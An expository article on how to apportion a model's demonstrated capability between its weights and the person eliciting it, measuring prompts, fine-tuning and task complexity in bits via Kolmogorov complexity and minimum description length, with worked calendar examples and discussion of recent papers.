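# Apportioning a demonstrated capability between the model and the person eliciting it

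## What an elicited result combines

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Developers and outside testers run these evaluations before and after a model's release, and some test for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems. Evaluators usually write careful prompts, train the model further on chosen examples, give it tools and run the test many times. A high score therefore comes from both the model and the elicitor, the person or team who does this work. The elicitor's contribution can be measured in bits, using algorithmic information theory and the related minimum description length principle.

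A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that it uses to compute those probabilities and that training adjusts. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that engineers train while leaving the original weights unchanged. A scaffold is the ordinary software around a model, which sends it prompts, runs its tools and loops over its outputs.

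### One score by four routes

Suppose four teams each test a model on a harmless task, naming the weekday on which a date fell. For 20 July 1969, the correct answer is Sunday. Each team uses 100 dates and reports 95 correct answers.

One team gave the model a date and asked only what day of the week it fell on. The ability to answer was therefore already in the weights, whether the model calculated the day or remembered calendars. Another team's prompt also explained which numbers to add for the year, month and century, and how to take the remainder after dividing by seven. That team's result shows that the model can follow written steps and do small sums, which is much less than knowing how calendars work.

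A third team fine-tuned its model on several thousand dates with their weekdays. The score alone doesn't establish whether the examples taught the model the calendar or only showed it the expected form of answer to a problem it could already solve.

The last team's expert drew twenty answers for each date and kept a correct one whenever there was one. A model that picks weekdays at random will get the right day at least once in twenty draws with probability 1 − (6/7)^20, or about 95%. So this score is what we would expect if the model knew nothing about the calendar and the expert supplied all the knowledge by picking out the correct answers.

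The difference matters when judging what other people could do with the same model. A stranger can repeat the bare question, but can reproduce the expert's result only if they already have the answers.

A dispute of this kind reached a Munich court in 2025. GEMA, a German music-rights society, complained that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of song lyrics on request. Euronews (2025) reported that OpenAI put the responsibility on users, arguing that no lyrics would appear without their input, and that the court rejected this argument. GEMA's prompts were simple. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a request to reproduce the chorus of "Atemlos" was enough to convince the court that the model had memorised the words. The request was too short to contain the chorus, so the words must have come from somewhere else.

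### Why "it can be elicited" says little

If GEMA had pasted the lyrics into the prompt and asked for them back, the same output would have been evidence only that the model can copy. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, against a definition that counts a text as memorised if any prompt elicits it. By that definition, a model that can repeat any string it receives has memorised everything. In their experiments, they instead count a text as memorised only if the shortest prompt that elicits it has fewer tokens than the text itself.

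A system that can follow arbitrary instructions will output anything if the instructions are long enough, and copying is the simplest case. The theory of computation has an exact version of this claim. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite set of rules and an unlimited tape for memory. A universal Turing machine can run any program someone writes on its tape, and a system with the same power is called Turing-complete.

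*Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that prompting is Turing-complete. There is one fixed transformer Γ (the transformer is the standard design for language models) such that, for every computable function φ, some finite prompt π makes Γ output φ(x) for every input x. The theorem is strong because the transformer stays the same for all functions and the prompt stays the same for all inputs, so neither can be just a table of answers. In the constructive proof, the prompt spells out a program in elementary instructions (move along a tape, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another line), and the transformer executes it step by step, writing a record of each step into its output.

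Qiu and colleagues designed Γ for the purpose and assumed exact arithmetic, so whether trained models behave this way remains open. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) reports a single prompt under which Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly applied all 2,027 rules of a universal string-rewriting system. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) reports the same result for a Llama 4 model and a smaller system of 1,857 rules, using an automated search that revised the prompt wherever the model got a rule wrong. In both cases, a simple outer procedure moves the model's reading window along a string of any length, which serves as the tape.

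Lewandowski and colleagues then repeated the experiment with untrained networks, whose weights were random numbers. They kept those weights fixed and trained only a codebook, a pair of small networks that translate the rewriting system's symbols into inputs for the random network and translate its outputs back into symbols. This also worked once the random network was large enough. They conclude that training adds nothing to what a model can compute and improves only its "programmability", the ease of finding a suitable prompt. But the codebook was trained with all 1,857 rules as targets, so it may have supplied much of the information that specifies the computation. A fair account would attribute that information to the elicitor.

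These results do not make every deployed model a perfect universal computer. In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that for some sets of questions, no transformer of the kind they study can be prompted to give every possible set of answers accurately if the prompt's length may grow only polynomially with the length of the answers. They see no conflict with Qiu and colleagues' result, because it uses a specially built transformer. Still, any model that copies reliably can be prompted to produce so many outputs that the existence of a prompt for a given output is not informative about the weights.

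Limiting the prompt's length makes an elicited text informative about the model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 prompts of ten tokens and 10^500 texts of a hundred tokens. If the model always picks its most probable next token, each prompt yields one output, so ten-token prompts can reach at most one in 10^450 of the hundred-token texts. The weights determine which ones. Yu and colleagues use the same counting to show that short prompts must miss some long answers. They also prove that when a prompt is much longer than the answer, the question tends to have little effect. The transformer gives the answer nearly the same probability for any other question of equal length with the same last token, so the answer is coming from the prompt.

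### Codelength

Token counts are a crude measure of length, because some tokens are easy to guess from what precedes them. Codelength corrects for this. If a probability model gives an outcome probability p, the outcome's codelength is −log2 p bits. An outcome with probability 1/2 has a codelength of one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 has a codelength of ten bits.

In the weekday task, if a model spreads its probability evenly over seven days, the codelength of the correct day is log2 7, or 2.81 bits. If the model puts 95% on the correct day, the codelength is only 0.07 bits. If it is confidently wrong and puts 1% on the correct day, the codelength is 6.64 bits, which is worse than a uniform guess. Probabilities multiply along a sequence, so codelengths add. The correct answers for 100 dates take about 281 bits under the uniform model and about 7 under the 95% model. *Excess Description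 Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard training loss on an example is exactly the codelength of its correct label, so anyone who trains language models computes it routinely.

Arithmetic coding achieves the codelength to within two bits for a whole message. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first symbols in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual symbol, divides that part among the possible second symbols, and so on. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, work through the string AIXI. Their toy model gives A a probability of 0.45, which leaves the interval from 0 to 0.45. It then gives I a probability of 0.6 after A, which leaves 0.09 to 0.36, a width of 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27. The message is the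 seven binary digits 0101010, which identify an interval wholly inside the one that remains after X and the final I. A receiver with the same model repeats the divisions to recover the letters.

When a language model supplies the probabilities, this procedure turns any text into a bit string, which is shorter the better the model predicts the text. Very different additions to a model can then be compared in bits. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) uses the procedure to measure prompts and fine-tuning examples, and measures adapters by the number of bits used to store their weights.

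### Kolmogorov complexity and the choice of machine

A codelength always depends on some probability model. Kolmogorov complexity replaces that model with the set of all programs. Fix a universal machine U. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U output x and halt:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }.

*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) gives the example of "01" repeated n times. A program can print this string, however long, using a short loop and the number n. Most strings can't be compressed this much. There are fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand n-bit strings can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

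The conditional form K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when the machine also receives y. The difference K(x) − K(x | y) is the number of bits that y saves. Here y is usually the model's weights, and K(x | y) is how much information somebody must still add to get x. A footnote by Schwarzschild and colleagues illustrates why both quantities are needed. The prompt "count from 1 to 1000" elicits an output far longer than itself, but nobody would call that output memorised. The string is simple even without the weights, so they save few bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues extend the definition from a single string to a whole task at a target score, and call the result task complexity.

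The obvious worry is the machine. A string that takes a long program in one language may take a short one in another. The invariance theorem limits the damage. Let M1 and M2 be two universal machines. Since M1 is universal, some program s makes it simulate M2. Take the shortest program for x on M2 and put s in front of it, and the result is a program for x on M1. It is longer by the length of s, plus a little to mark where one part ends. The same works in the other direction. Hence there is a constant α, depending on the two machines and not on x, with

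|K_M1(x) − K_M2(x)| ≤ α.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues prove the same statement for task complexity.

The theorem sets no upper limit on α, which in this field can be as large as the quantity being measured. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use a Python interpreter as their machine and count all Python libraries as part of it, so the libraries add nothing to a program's length. They acknowledge that someone could abuse this rule by hiding a solution in a library, and say they did not. They report that a program of 4,358 bits raises the open model Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on a test of grade-school mathematics, on which the unadapted models they tried scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. But the bare script for their prompt-based methods takes 3,704 bits. If one of those methods produced the result, as was the case for most of their shortest programs, then only 654 bits were prompt and the rest was Python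 boilerplate, which might be shorter or longer in another language.

The most extreme choice of reference machine is one with the language model built in. Pass (2026), in *The Value of a Prompt*, chooses such a machine, arguing that the model's own production process is the natural reference for measuring what an input contributed to it. If this machine is universal, the invariance theorem still limits the difference between description lengths on it and on a bare machine to a constant. But that constant can approach the size of the weights, about 5 × 10^11 bits for a model with 32 billion weights at 16 bits each. A figure in bits therefore means little unless the reader knows which machine it assumes.

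Also, no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. A program that outputs x shows that K(x) is at most that program's length, but someone may always find a shorter one.

### Two-part description length

The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, is a practical relative of Kolmogorov complexity. To describe data D, first describe a hypothesis M and then describe the data with its help:

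L(D; M) = L(M) + L(D | M).

The best hypothesis is the one with the smallest total number of bits. Suppose a program for the calendar rule takes 1,000 bits, after which the weekdays need no more bits. Listing the weekdays outright takes 2.81 bits per date. For 100 dates the list is shorter, at 281 bits. From 357 dates on, the rule is shorter, and the difference grows with each additional date.

On a short test, an elicitor can raise the score as much by putting the answers in the prompt as by supplying a method, and can do it with fewer tokens. Yu and colleagues prove a similar result. A prompt's performance on a sample of questions is guaranteed to carry over to new questions only if the number of questions in the sample is large relative to the number of tokens in the prompt.

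Two-part coding also requires a decision about whether to count the model's weights, which can be far larger than everything else. Delétang and colleagues used Llama 2, with 7 billion weights, to compress a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size. Counting the weights raised the figure to 1,408.9%. Someone who wants to store Wikipedia needs to count them. But an evaluator is assessing a model that already exists, and anyone with access to it gets the weights without having to describe them, so it is natural to treat the weights as given and count only the rest.

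### Why a small number of bits matters

Donoway and colleagues warn that if a capability is latent in the model, people with limited resources may be able to bring it out with little data and computing power. If somebody must first teach the capability, the barrier is higher and more predictable. Before anyone tries either, a latent capability and an absent one may produce the same poor score. This is why the count might one day inform capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards.

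In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Claude Haiku, attempt a problem, put ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt to the stronger Claude Opus, and revise using the answers, which carried exactly ten bits. This rescued 23.3% of the grade-school problems that Haiku had failed and a stronger model could solve. Because Haiku had also received ten extra rounds of work, they ran a control in which it answered its own questions, and this rescued 19.1%. Across their eight benchmarks, the advantage of Opus's answers over the control ranged from about 9 percentage points on geometry to minus 4 on competition mathematics. Most of the improvement therefore came from the scaffold and the extra computation rather than from the ten bits.

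A short addition can still take a lot of work to find. Yu and colleagues prove that finding the best prompt of limited length is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. A prompt of a few hundred bits may therefore have taken weeks of skilled search. Once someone has published it, though, the next person only has to paste it in.

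## Fixing the task, the score and what counts as given

In the weekday example, all four teams faced the same kind of question, and it was clear what each had added. Real evaluators have to settle these points themselves, and two of them can report figures for the same model that differ by hundreds of thousands of bits without either being wrong. They may have drawn different questions, set different pass marks, or disagreed about whether a reference work counts as part of the elicitor's contribution. *Eval Factsheets* (2025), a framework for documenting AI evaluations, includes a statement of scope so that readers can see which claims a result supports. In *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, Perrier (2025) makes the stronger claim that what counts as an AI capability depends on the measurement operations and scales people choose.

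### The task and the score

Vergara-Browne and colleagues define a task T as four things: a set X of possible inputs, a set Y of possible outputs, a probability distribution p over the inputs, and a scoring function S that takes an input and an output and returns a number. In the weekday task, an input is a date and an output is a piece of text. The distribution p fixes how often each date comes up. S returns 1 for the right weekday and 0 for anything else. The score of a program P is its average result over inputs drawn from p:

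score_T(P) = E_{x∼p} [ S(x, P(x)) ].

A program solves T_δ, the task T at target δ, if its score is at least δ.

Each of these choices changes how long a program must be. If p draws dates only from 1901 to 2099, every fourth year is a leap year, and the program can leave out the exceptions for century years. If p goes back to 1800, the program needs those exceptions to get a perfect score. A program that always answers "Sunday" is right about one time in seven, so a very short program can reach a target of 14%. If S accepts only a single capitalised word, the elicitor must use some bits to specify that format, even if the model can work out every weekday correctly.

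The score is an average over everything p can produce, but evaluators estimate it from a finite test. If a program gets 95 of 100 random dates right, the estimate has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the true score could easily be 92% or 98%. If whoever wrote the program had already seen those 100 dates, the true score could be far lower.

### Two complexities and their difference

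The complexity of the task at target δ is the length of the shortest program that solves it without the model:

C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P) ≥ δ }.

The program must be self-contained, which means that it can use only what is written in it, the input, and whatever the machine provides. The conditional complexity allows the program to read the model's weights θ as well. With P_θ for a program that has this access,

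C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }.

The difference between them is the information the model contains about the task at that target:

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ).

Suppose the shortest calendar program that reaches 95% takes 1,000 bits, and the shortest that reaches 95% by putting the question to a certain model takes 100. Then the model contains 900 bits about the task. Vergara-Browne and colleagues call a model (b, δ)-adaptable to a task if C(T_δ | θ) ≤ b, so this one is (100, 95%)-adaptable. They found no principled value of b below which an adaptation is superficial, so they report the whole length–performance curve. The minimum length can't fall as the target score rises, because any program that reaches 95% also reaches 90%.

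Two inequalities hold for every task, target and model:

C(T_δ | θ) ≤ C(T_δ) ≤ C(T_δ | θ) + K(θ) + O(1).

The left-hand inequality holds because the shortest program that solves the task without the model still solves it when given the weights, which it can ignore. On some machines, ignoring an input takes a few extra bits, so I(T_δ; θ) is never negative, apart from those few bits. Evaluators can use the inequality as a check. If an elicitor's prompt and script come to 3,000 bits, and a known 1,000-bit program reaches the same score without a model, the result is no evidence that the model contains any information about calendars.

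The right-hand inequality holds because the model can be written into the program. Putting the shortest description of θ, which takes K(θ) bits, in front of the shortest program that solves the task with θ gives a program that needs no outside model. The O(1) term is the fixed number of bits that join the two parts. Rearranging the inequality shows that a model contains at most about K(θ) bits on any task.

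This limit is too high to be useful for a large trained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that an ordinary zip program shrank their models' weights by only about a fifth, which leaves about 4 × 10^11 bits for the largest. The limit is much lower for an untrained network, because software usually generates its "random" weights from a short seed. A program of perhaps a few thousand bits can reproduce them all, so the network can't contain more information than that about anything.

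### What comes free

All these lengths depend on what is already built into the machine. Suppose the task is to give the Latin name of any of 10,000 bird species from its English name, with a perfect score. A published checklist contains every name, and writing it into a program takes 60 bits per bird, or 600,000 bits. The code to look up a name in the checklist or ask a model takes another 500 bits. The shortest programs are then as follows.

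| | Evaluator counts the checklist | Checklist comes free |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 600,500 bits | 500 bits |
| Model that knows the names | 500 bits | 500 bits |
| Model that doesn't know them | 600,500 bits | 500 bits |

If the evaluator counts the checklist, the first model contains 600,000 bits about the task and the other contains none. If the evaluator treats the checklist as given, neither contains any, and the measurement doesn't distinguish them. The same happens when an evaluator treats a software library or a textbook as part of the machine.

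Which column is right depends on the question. The checklist should count if the question is what the weights contain, but not if it is how much the model adds for a person with an internet connection, who could look the names up anyway. Even then a few bits remain, because choosing one document out of a billion takes about 30 bits. If an expert told the model which manual to read, those bits should be credited to the expert.

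Fixed text around the prompt raises the same issue. Pass allows an evaluator to treat a chat template (the markup that separates the user's words from the model's) or a standing instruction as part of the reference model. This is sensible for text that every user of a product gets, but if somebody moves a hint from the prompt into the standing instruction, the hint no longer counts as the elicitor's contribution. One way to prevent this is to treat text as part of the model only if it stays the same across all evaluations of that model, and to count the rest as the elicitor's contribution.

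The evaluator must also decide how to treat tools. In Pass's scheme, a reply from a search engine or calculator joins the model's working transcript and adds no bits to the count, though the evaluator should count the time it takes. If the search engine returns the bird checklist, the names count as a joint product of the model and the tool.

Finally, evaluators have to say which version of the weights they mean. Developers usually follow the first long stage of training with post-training, which turns a predictor of text into an assistant. An evaluator who takes the post-trained weights as given counts everything the developers added at that stage as part of the model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that much shorter programs were enough when they started from post-trained weights, though for two of their tests the post-training had included closely related material.

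### Naming the output

A scoring function can accept many different outputs for the same task. Pass's measure instead counts the bits a prompt saves in producing one exact output, which the paper calls the artifact, so the choice of artifact can determine the result.

Pass gives the example of a model that proves a conjecture of Paul Erdős without a prompt. Somebody adds a random string to the end of the proof, declares the two together to be the artifact, and writes a prompt that contains the string. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a random string of 1,000 tokens has a codelength of roughly 16,600 bits without the prompt and close to zero with it. The prompt therefore gets credit for about 16,600 bits, even though the model found the whole proof alone. Pass regards this as correct behaviour for a measure of description length and holds whoever declares the artifact responsible.

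The remedy is to score the verdict of a verifier, where one exists. A verifier is a program, such as a proof checker, that checks whether an output is acceptable. It reads the model's transcript and adds one word, "accept" or "reject". That word becomes the artifact, so padding can't lengthen it. Because the verifier is deterministic, "accept" takes zero bits to encode after a transcript with a valid proof and is impossible after any other. The only remaining comparison is how much computation the model typically needs before the verifier accepts, with and without the prompt.

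If a short program can check proofs, a slightly longer one can try every possible string until one passes. Provided each problem has a proof, C(T_δ) is small even without a model, because the definition sets no limit on running time. A model that finds proofs in minutes therefore saves an enormous amount of time on such a task, but hardly any bits of program length.

Many outputs, such as essays and designs, have no verifier. Pass suggests rewriting such an output without changing its meaning and then measuring the prompt again, in the hope that the rewriting removes any padding, but it leaves the method for future work. Until that method is developed, evaluators of open-ended tasks have to publish either the exact output they scored or the rule they used to accept other outputs.

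### Why every estimate is an upper bound

As with Kolmogorov complexity, a program that reaches the target gives only an upper bound on C(T_δ | θ), apart from sampling error in the score. Proving that it is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those run for a very long time, and no general procedure can tell which will eventually stop with an answer, so nobody can compute the exact value in every case. A time limit removes that obstacle in principle, but the number of programs to try doubles with each extra bit.

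Gregory Chaitin's incompleteness theorem, from the early 1970s, places a similar limit on proof. It applies to any consistent formal system that has mechanically checkable proofs and can express basic facts about programs. For each such system, there is a number L such that the system can't prove K(x) > L for any specific string x, even though the statement is true of all but finitely many strings. The argument uses a program that searches the system's proofs in order until it finds one showing that K(x) > L for some string x, and then prints x. The search procedure takes a fixed number of bits, c, and writing down L takes about log2 L more. If c is 5,000 and L is 5,100, the whole program is about 5,012 bits long. If it found such a proof, it would print a string that the system had proved needs more than 5,100 bits. That would be a contradiction, so no such proof exists.

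Producing one fixed string is a task, so the limit also applies to task complexity, and giving the program access to θ doesn't remove it. For instance, nobody can prove that a particular long string takes at least a million bits to get out of a given model, even if it does.

An evaluator can still get lower bounds that hold with high probability by choosing the answers at random. Suppose the evaluator writes 100 yes-or-no questions and, after the model's training has ended, tosses a fair coin to decide each correct answer. There are 2^100 possible answer lists and fewer than 2^90 programs shorter than 90 bits, so the probability that any of those programs gets every answer right is below one in a thousand, whatever the weights contain. No argument of this kind works for calendars or translation, because their answers aren't random.

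The one-sidedness is most serious for I(T_δ; θ), because it is a difference between two such quantities. In the calendar example, the model contained 900 bits about the task if the programs of 1,000 and 100 bits were the shortest possible, but an evaluator knows only that they were the shortest anyone found. If an undiscovered 80-bit program solves the task with no model, the model contains at most 80 bits about it and perhaps none. Vergara-Browne and colleagues say they can't measure I(T_δ; θ) directly because that would require the shortest program without any pre-trained model, so they base their experiments on C(T_δ | θ) alone. They still suggest using I(T_δ; θ) to judge whether publishing a model's weights would make an unsafe task easier, which would first require a credible estimate of how hard the task is without the model.

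### What it takes to have a capability

A team that finds no short program has learned only that its search failed. Cognitive scientists have long made a similar point by distinguishing competence from performance. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) defines performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Good performance and competence can each occur without the other. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that can't answer a test of reasoning about false beliefs in the required format, but may still show the competence in the probabilities it assigns to different completions. Codelength can pick up such evidence because it uses those probabilities and doesn't require a well-formed answer.

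The phrase "ideal conditions" leaves open how much help the conditions may include. Philosophers who defend a conditional analysis of ability say, roughly, that a person can do whatever they would succeed at if they tried. Applying this to a language model requires a substitute for trying. One version counts an output as an attempt at a task if that best explains the output, and tests the explanation by changing the input. The output should change if the new input differs in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same otherwise. On this version, the model has the ability if its attempts reliably succeed under some set of test conditions.

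A prompt that tells a model to answer "Sunday" for every date gives the right answer for 20 July 1969. It gives the same answer for 21 July, so it doesn't make the model work out the weekday. Task complexity handles this case through the distribution p, since over many dates the prompt is right only one time in seven.

Memorised test answers are harder to handle. If the model saw the hundred test dates in training, a very short program gets a perfect score on them. The low bit count is correct, because the answers are in the weights, but it doesn't show that the model can handle other dates. The conditional analysis checks this by testing altered dates, and an evaluator who counts bits must do the same by making p cover more than the test dates.

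The conditional analysis has a gap too, because it doesn't measure how much the elicitor supplied. Suppose a prompt sets out the full method for finding a weekday. The output now changes with the date and stays the same when someone rewords the question, so it counts as an attempt, and it succeeds. According to the conditional analysis, the model can therefore name weekdays under those test conditions. Description length fills the gap by recording that the elicitor supplied, say, 1,000 bits of method, whereas another model needed only the question.

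*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses a different formal definition, in which a model has a capability if its average performance over a distribution of questions and prompts is clearly above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. If only one of a thousand prompt templates works, the average is close to zero and the capability counts as missing. On a machine that has the templates built in, picking the right one takes about 10 bits, so the conditional complexity is very low. The average better predicts what an ordinary user will see, while the bit count better predicts what someone who knows the right template can get. The paper also calls a capability latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training. Without a limit on prompt length, a great many capabilities would count as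 latent.

*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) treats capabilities as dispositions, stable properties that link conditions to behaviour as fragility links a knock to a breakage. It argues that to measure one, a researcher must propose which features of the context matter causally, measure those features independently, and then map how changes in them affect the probability of the behaviour. It objects that benchmark averages skip all of these steps. A length–performance curve goes part of the way, since it records how the score changes with the amount of added information. But two prompts of 500 bits may have nothing in common except their length, and the curve doesn't show why one works better. The better prompt might have supplied a missing fact, or got the model to attempt something it could already do.

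*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) follows psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities, in using a more demanding definition. It describes a capability as an underlying property that explains and predicts success across tasks, with the difficulty of each item measured separately. Conditional complexity, by contrast, applies to one task at one target score. A model that needs 100 bits to name weekdays might need 100 or 100,000 to work out the date of Easter, and finding out would require a second measurement.

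## Measuring what a prompt contributes

A prompt's length and its value can both be measured in bits. The length is the number of bits needed to write the prompt down, and the value is the number of bits by which the prompt makes a stated output more likely. The two are easy to confuse because both are calculated from the model's own probabilities. But length doesn't determine value, since a long prompt may have no effect and a single word may change everything that follows it.

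### The length of a prompt

When the weights count as given, the obvious way to write a prompt down is to encode it with the model. For a prompt p made of the tokens p_1 to p_k, the length is

len(p) = −log2 P(p_1) − log2 P(p_2 | p_1) − … − log2 P(p_k | p_1 … p_{k−1}),

plus a few bits to mark the end. Vergara-Browne and colleagues turn this into a working program. The program stores the compressed prompt as a number, uses the model to decode it, puts the recovered text in front of each test question, and runs the model again to get an answer. They count only the finished program, so the effort of finding the prompt adds nothing to its length.

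Twenty tokens of ordinary English take about 60 bits to encode, at perhaps three bits each. Twenty tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 take at least 332 bits on average, whichever model is used. The two prompts have the same token count, but an elicitor who found the random-looking one had to specify far more information.

The length also depends on the model. A request full of organ-builders' jargon is shorter under a model trained on many books about organs, because that model predicts the jargon better. This is correct for a conditional measure, but it means the same prompt can have different lengths under two models before either has answered.

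### The shortest prompt for a text

Any particular prompt may be longer than it needs to be. Cosma (2026), in *Prompting Complexity*, defines a quantity for the best case. Take a fixed model f, tuned to follow instructions and set to give the same output every time it receives the same prompt. The prompting complexity of a text t is the length of the shortest plausible prompt that makes f output t:

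Ψ_f(t) = min { |p| : p is plausible and f(p) = t }.

Cosma gives the example of two people who email each other through the same model. Alice writes a few rough notes and has the model expand them into a polished message, and Bob replies in the same way. Anyone with the model could regenerate the long emails from the notes, so the notes contain nearly all the information.

Two variants do not require the output to match t exactly. Soft prompting complexity accepts any output within a chosen distance of t. Behavioural prompting complexity accepts any output that meets a specification, such as naming the right weekday in any words. The behavioural version allows only prompts but is otherwise close to conditional task complexity, which also allows fine-tuning data, adapters and any other program.

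Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, prompting complexity has no invariance theorem. That theorem relies on one machine simulating another, and a prompt can't in general make one language model simulate another. A text that one model produces from a short prompt may therefore be impossible to get from another, and no constant bounds the difference between models. Prompting complexity is computable, however, because a model with a finite context window accepts only finitely many prompts, and one could try them all. There are too many to try in practice, so a prompt that works gives only an upper bound, as with the other measures.

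The word "plausible" limits the search to readable text, excluding arbitrary strings of tokens. Encoding the prompt with the model's probabilities has a similar effect without a fixed boundary, because less probable strings take more bits.

### The value of a prompt

Length doesn't show whether the prompt did anything. Pass measures that by comparing the output's codelength with and without it. The simplest case is a model that answers directly, with no working beforehand. The probability that it outputs z = z_1 … z_n after prompt p is the product of its probabilities for each token in turn and for stopping after the last one. The codelength of z is −log2 P(z) without the prompt and −log2 P(z | p) with it. The prompt value is the difference:

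value(p; z) = −log2 P(z) − (−log2 P(z | p)) = log2 [ P(z | p) / P(z) ].

The probabilities multiply along the text, so the value is also a sum with one term for each token and one for the stop. In the output "20 July 1969 was a Sunday", a prompt explaining the calendar might add almost nothing until the last word, where it would add nearly all of its value. The calculation needs 2(n + 1) probabilities for an output of n tokens. If each log-probability may be off by 0.01 bits, the value of a prompt for a 500-token output may be off by about 10 bits.

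Both probabilities are conditional on the same background, and the evaluator has to decide whether that background includes the question. Suppose it doesn't, and a model given no question outputs "Sunday" one time in a million. If the model guesses when asked about the date, the probability rises to one in seven, so the question alone gets a value of 17 bits for producing a guess. If the background includes the question, the value measures only the help given beyond it.

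Pass connects this ratio of probabilities to program length by treating the model and its sampling software as the reference machine. Sampling software uses random numbers to choose among tokens. Pass replaces them with a single number between 0 and 1, written in binary, which determines the whole output through the interval procedure of arithmetic coding. Each possible output has an interval whose width equals its probability. A program is the first m binary digits of the number, which confine the number to an interval of width 2^(−m). The program forces output z if this interval lies entirely inside z's interval. K_M(z | p) is the length of the shortest program that forces z after prompt p.

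Pass proves that this length is never below the codelength and exceeds it by less than two bits:

0 ≤ K_M(z | p) − (−log2 P(z | p)) < 2.

The lower limit holds because an interval that fits inside another can't be wider than it. The upper limit follows from dividing the line from 0 to 1 into equal cells of width 2^(−m). Any interval at least two cells wide contains a whole cell, wherever it begins. So the smallest m for which 2 × 2^(−m) is at most P(z | p) is enough, and that m is less than −log2 P(z | p) + 2. For example, if z has the interval from 0.3 to 0.6, its codelength is 1.74 bits. No quarter of the line fits inside that interval, but the eighth from 0.375 to 0.5 does, so the shortest program is the three digits 011.

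The same limits apply without the prompt, so the prompt value and the corresponding difference in program lengths also agree to within two bits. This K_M is much easier to compute than prompting complexity, because Pass takes the prompt as given and counts the random digits still needed to get the output. In Cosma's definition, the prompt is the program, and someone has to search for the shortest one.

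### One value, two lengths

Suppose a prompt raises the probability of an output from 2^(−40) to 2^(−5). The prompt's value is 40 − 5 = 35 bits. Sampling the output once would take about a trillion attempts on average without the prompt and 32 with it. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) also connects bits with search time, showing that the logarithm of the greatest speed-up a universal problem-solver can get from training data equals the algorithmic information the data share with the solution.

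Encoding the output takes 40 bits alone and 5 bits given the prompt. This 35-bit difference is the same whether the prompt itself takes 10 bits or 300, but the total changes. With the 10-bit prompt, the prompt and output together take 15 bits. With the 300-bit prompt, they take 305, which is more than encoding the output directly.

The 300-bit prompt is long enough to spell out the output several times over, but a 10-bit prompt is too short to spell it out at all. Prompts that short can make very few outputs likely, for the same reason that ten-token prompts miss almost all hundred-token texts. If the model spreads its unprompted probability evenly over 2^40 outputs, all the prompts of up to 10 bits together can raise at most one output in 33 million to a probability of 1/32 or more. Success with such a short prompt is therefore evidence about the weights.

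Much shorter prompts can have much larger values. Pass gives the example of a single-token trigger that is worth hundreds of bits for a long output, and compares it to a short key that decrypts a long message. A more ordinary example is a memorised song chorus of 200 tokens. If the model needs 600 bits to encode the chorus unprompted and 20 bits after a request naming the song, the request is worth 580 bits, though it might take only 40 bits to write.

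In the classical theory, a prompt p can't shorten the description of z by much more than p's own length. A program for z can begin by writing out p and then use it, so K(z) is at most about K(p) + K(z | p). P(z) has no such limit, because a model running without a prompt doesn't first try useful prompts on itself. Prompt value is therefore a poor measure of how much information the elicitor supplied. The person who asked for the chorus supplied about 40 bits. The other 540 were in the weights, but the model was unlikely to produce them unasked.

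A prompt's value can also be negative. If a model puts 95% on the right weekday and a misleading prompt cuts this to 1%, the prompt's value is −6.57 bits. In the classical theory, an input can't lower the value by more than a constant, because a program can ignore it. A language model can't be relied on to ignore an unhelpful input, even a true one. Pass tested a small reasoning model on twelve grade-school problems, supplying the correct first step of each solution. On six problems, the step had a positive value when the model's working was counted, but on five of those six it made the right answer less likely when the model had to answer immediately. The simple ratio can therefore have the wrong sign for models that work before answering, and Pass's full measure also includes a penalty for the working.

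### Supplying the answer or naming a method

Suppose a model guesses weekdays at random, and an elicitor wants it to pass a test on the weekdays of 100 dates. One prompt lists the answers. Another only tells the model to use Zeller's congruence, a nineteenth-century formula for weekdays, and the model then assigns 95% probability to the right day. A different model has never seen the formula and needs the whole method written out to do as well.

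| Prompt | Length | Value on the 100 test dates | Value on 100 new dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of answers | about 300 bits | 281 bits | 0 bits |
| Name of a method the model knows | about 30 bits | 273 bits | 273 bits |
| Full method, for a model that lacks it | about 1,000 bits | 273 bits | 273 bits |

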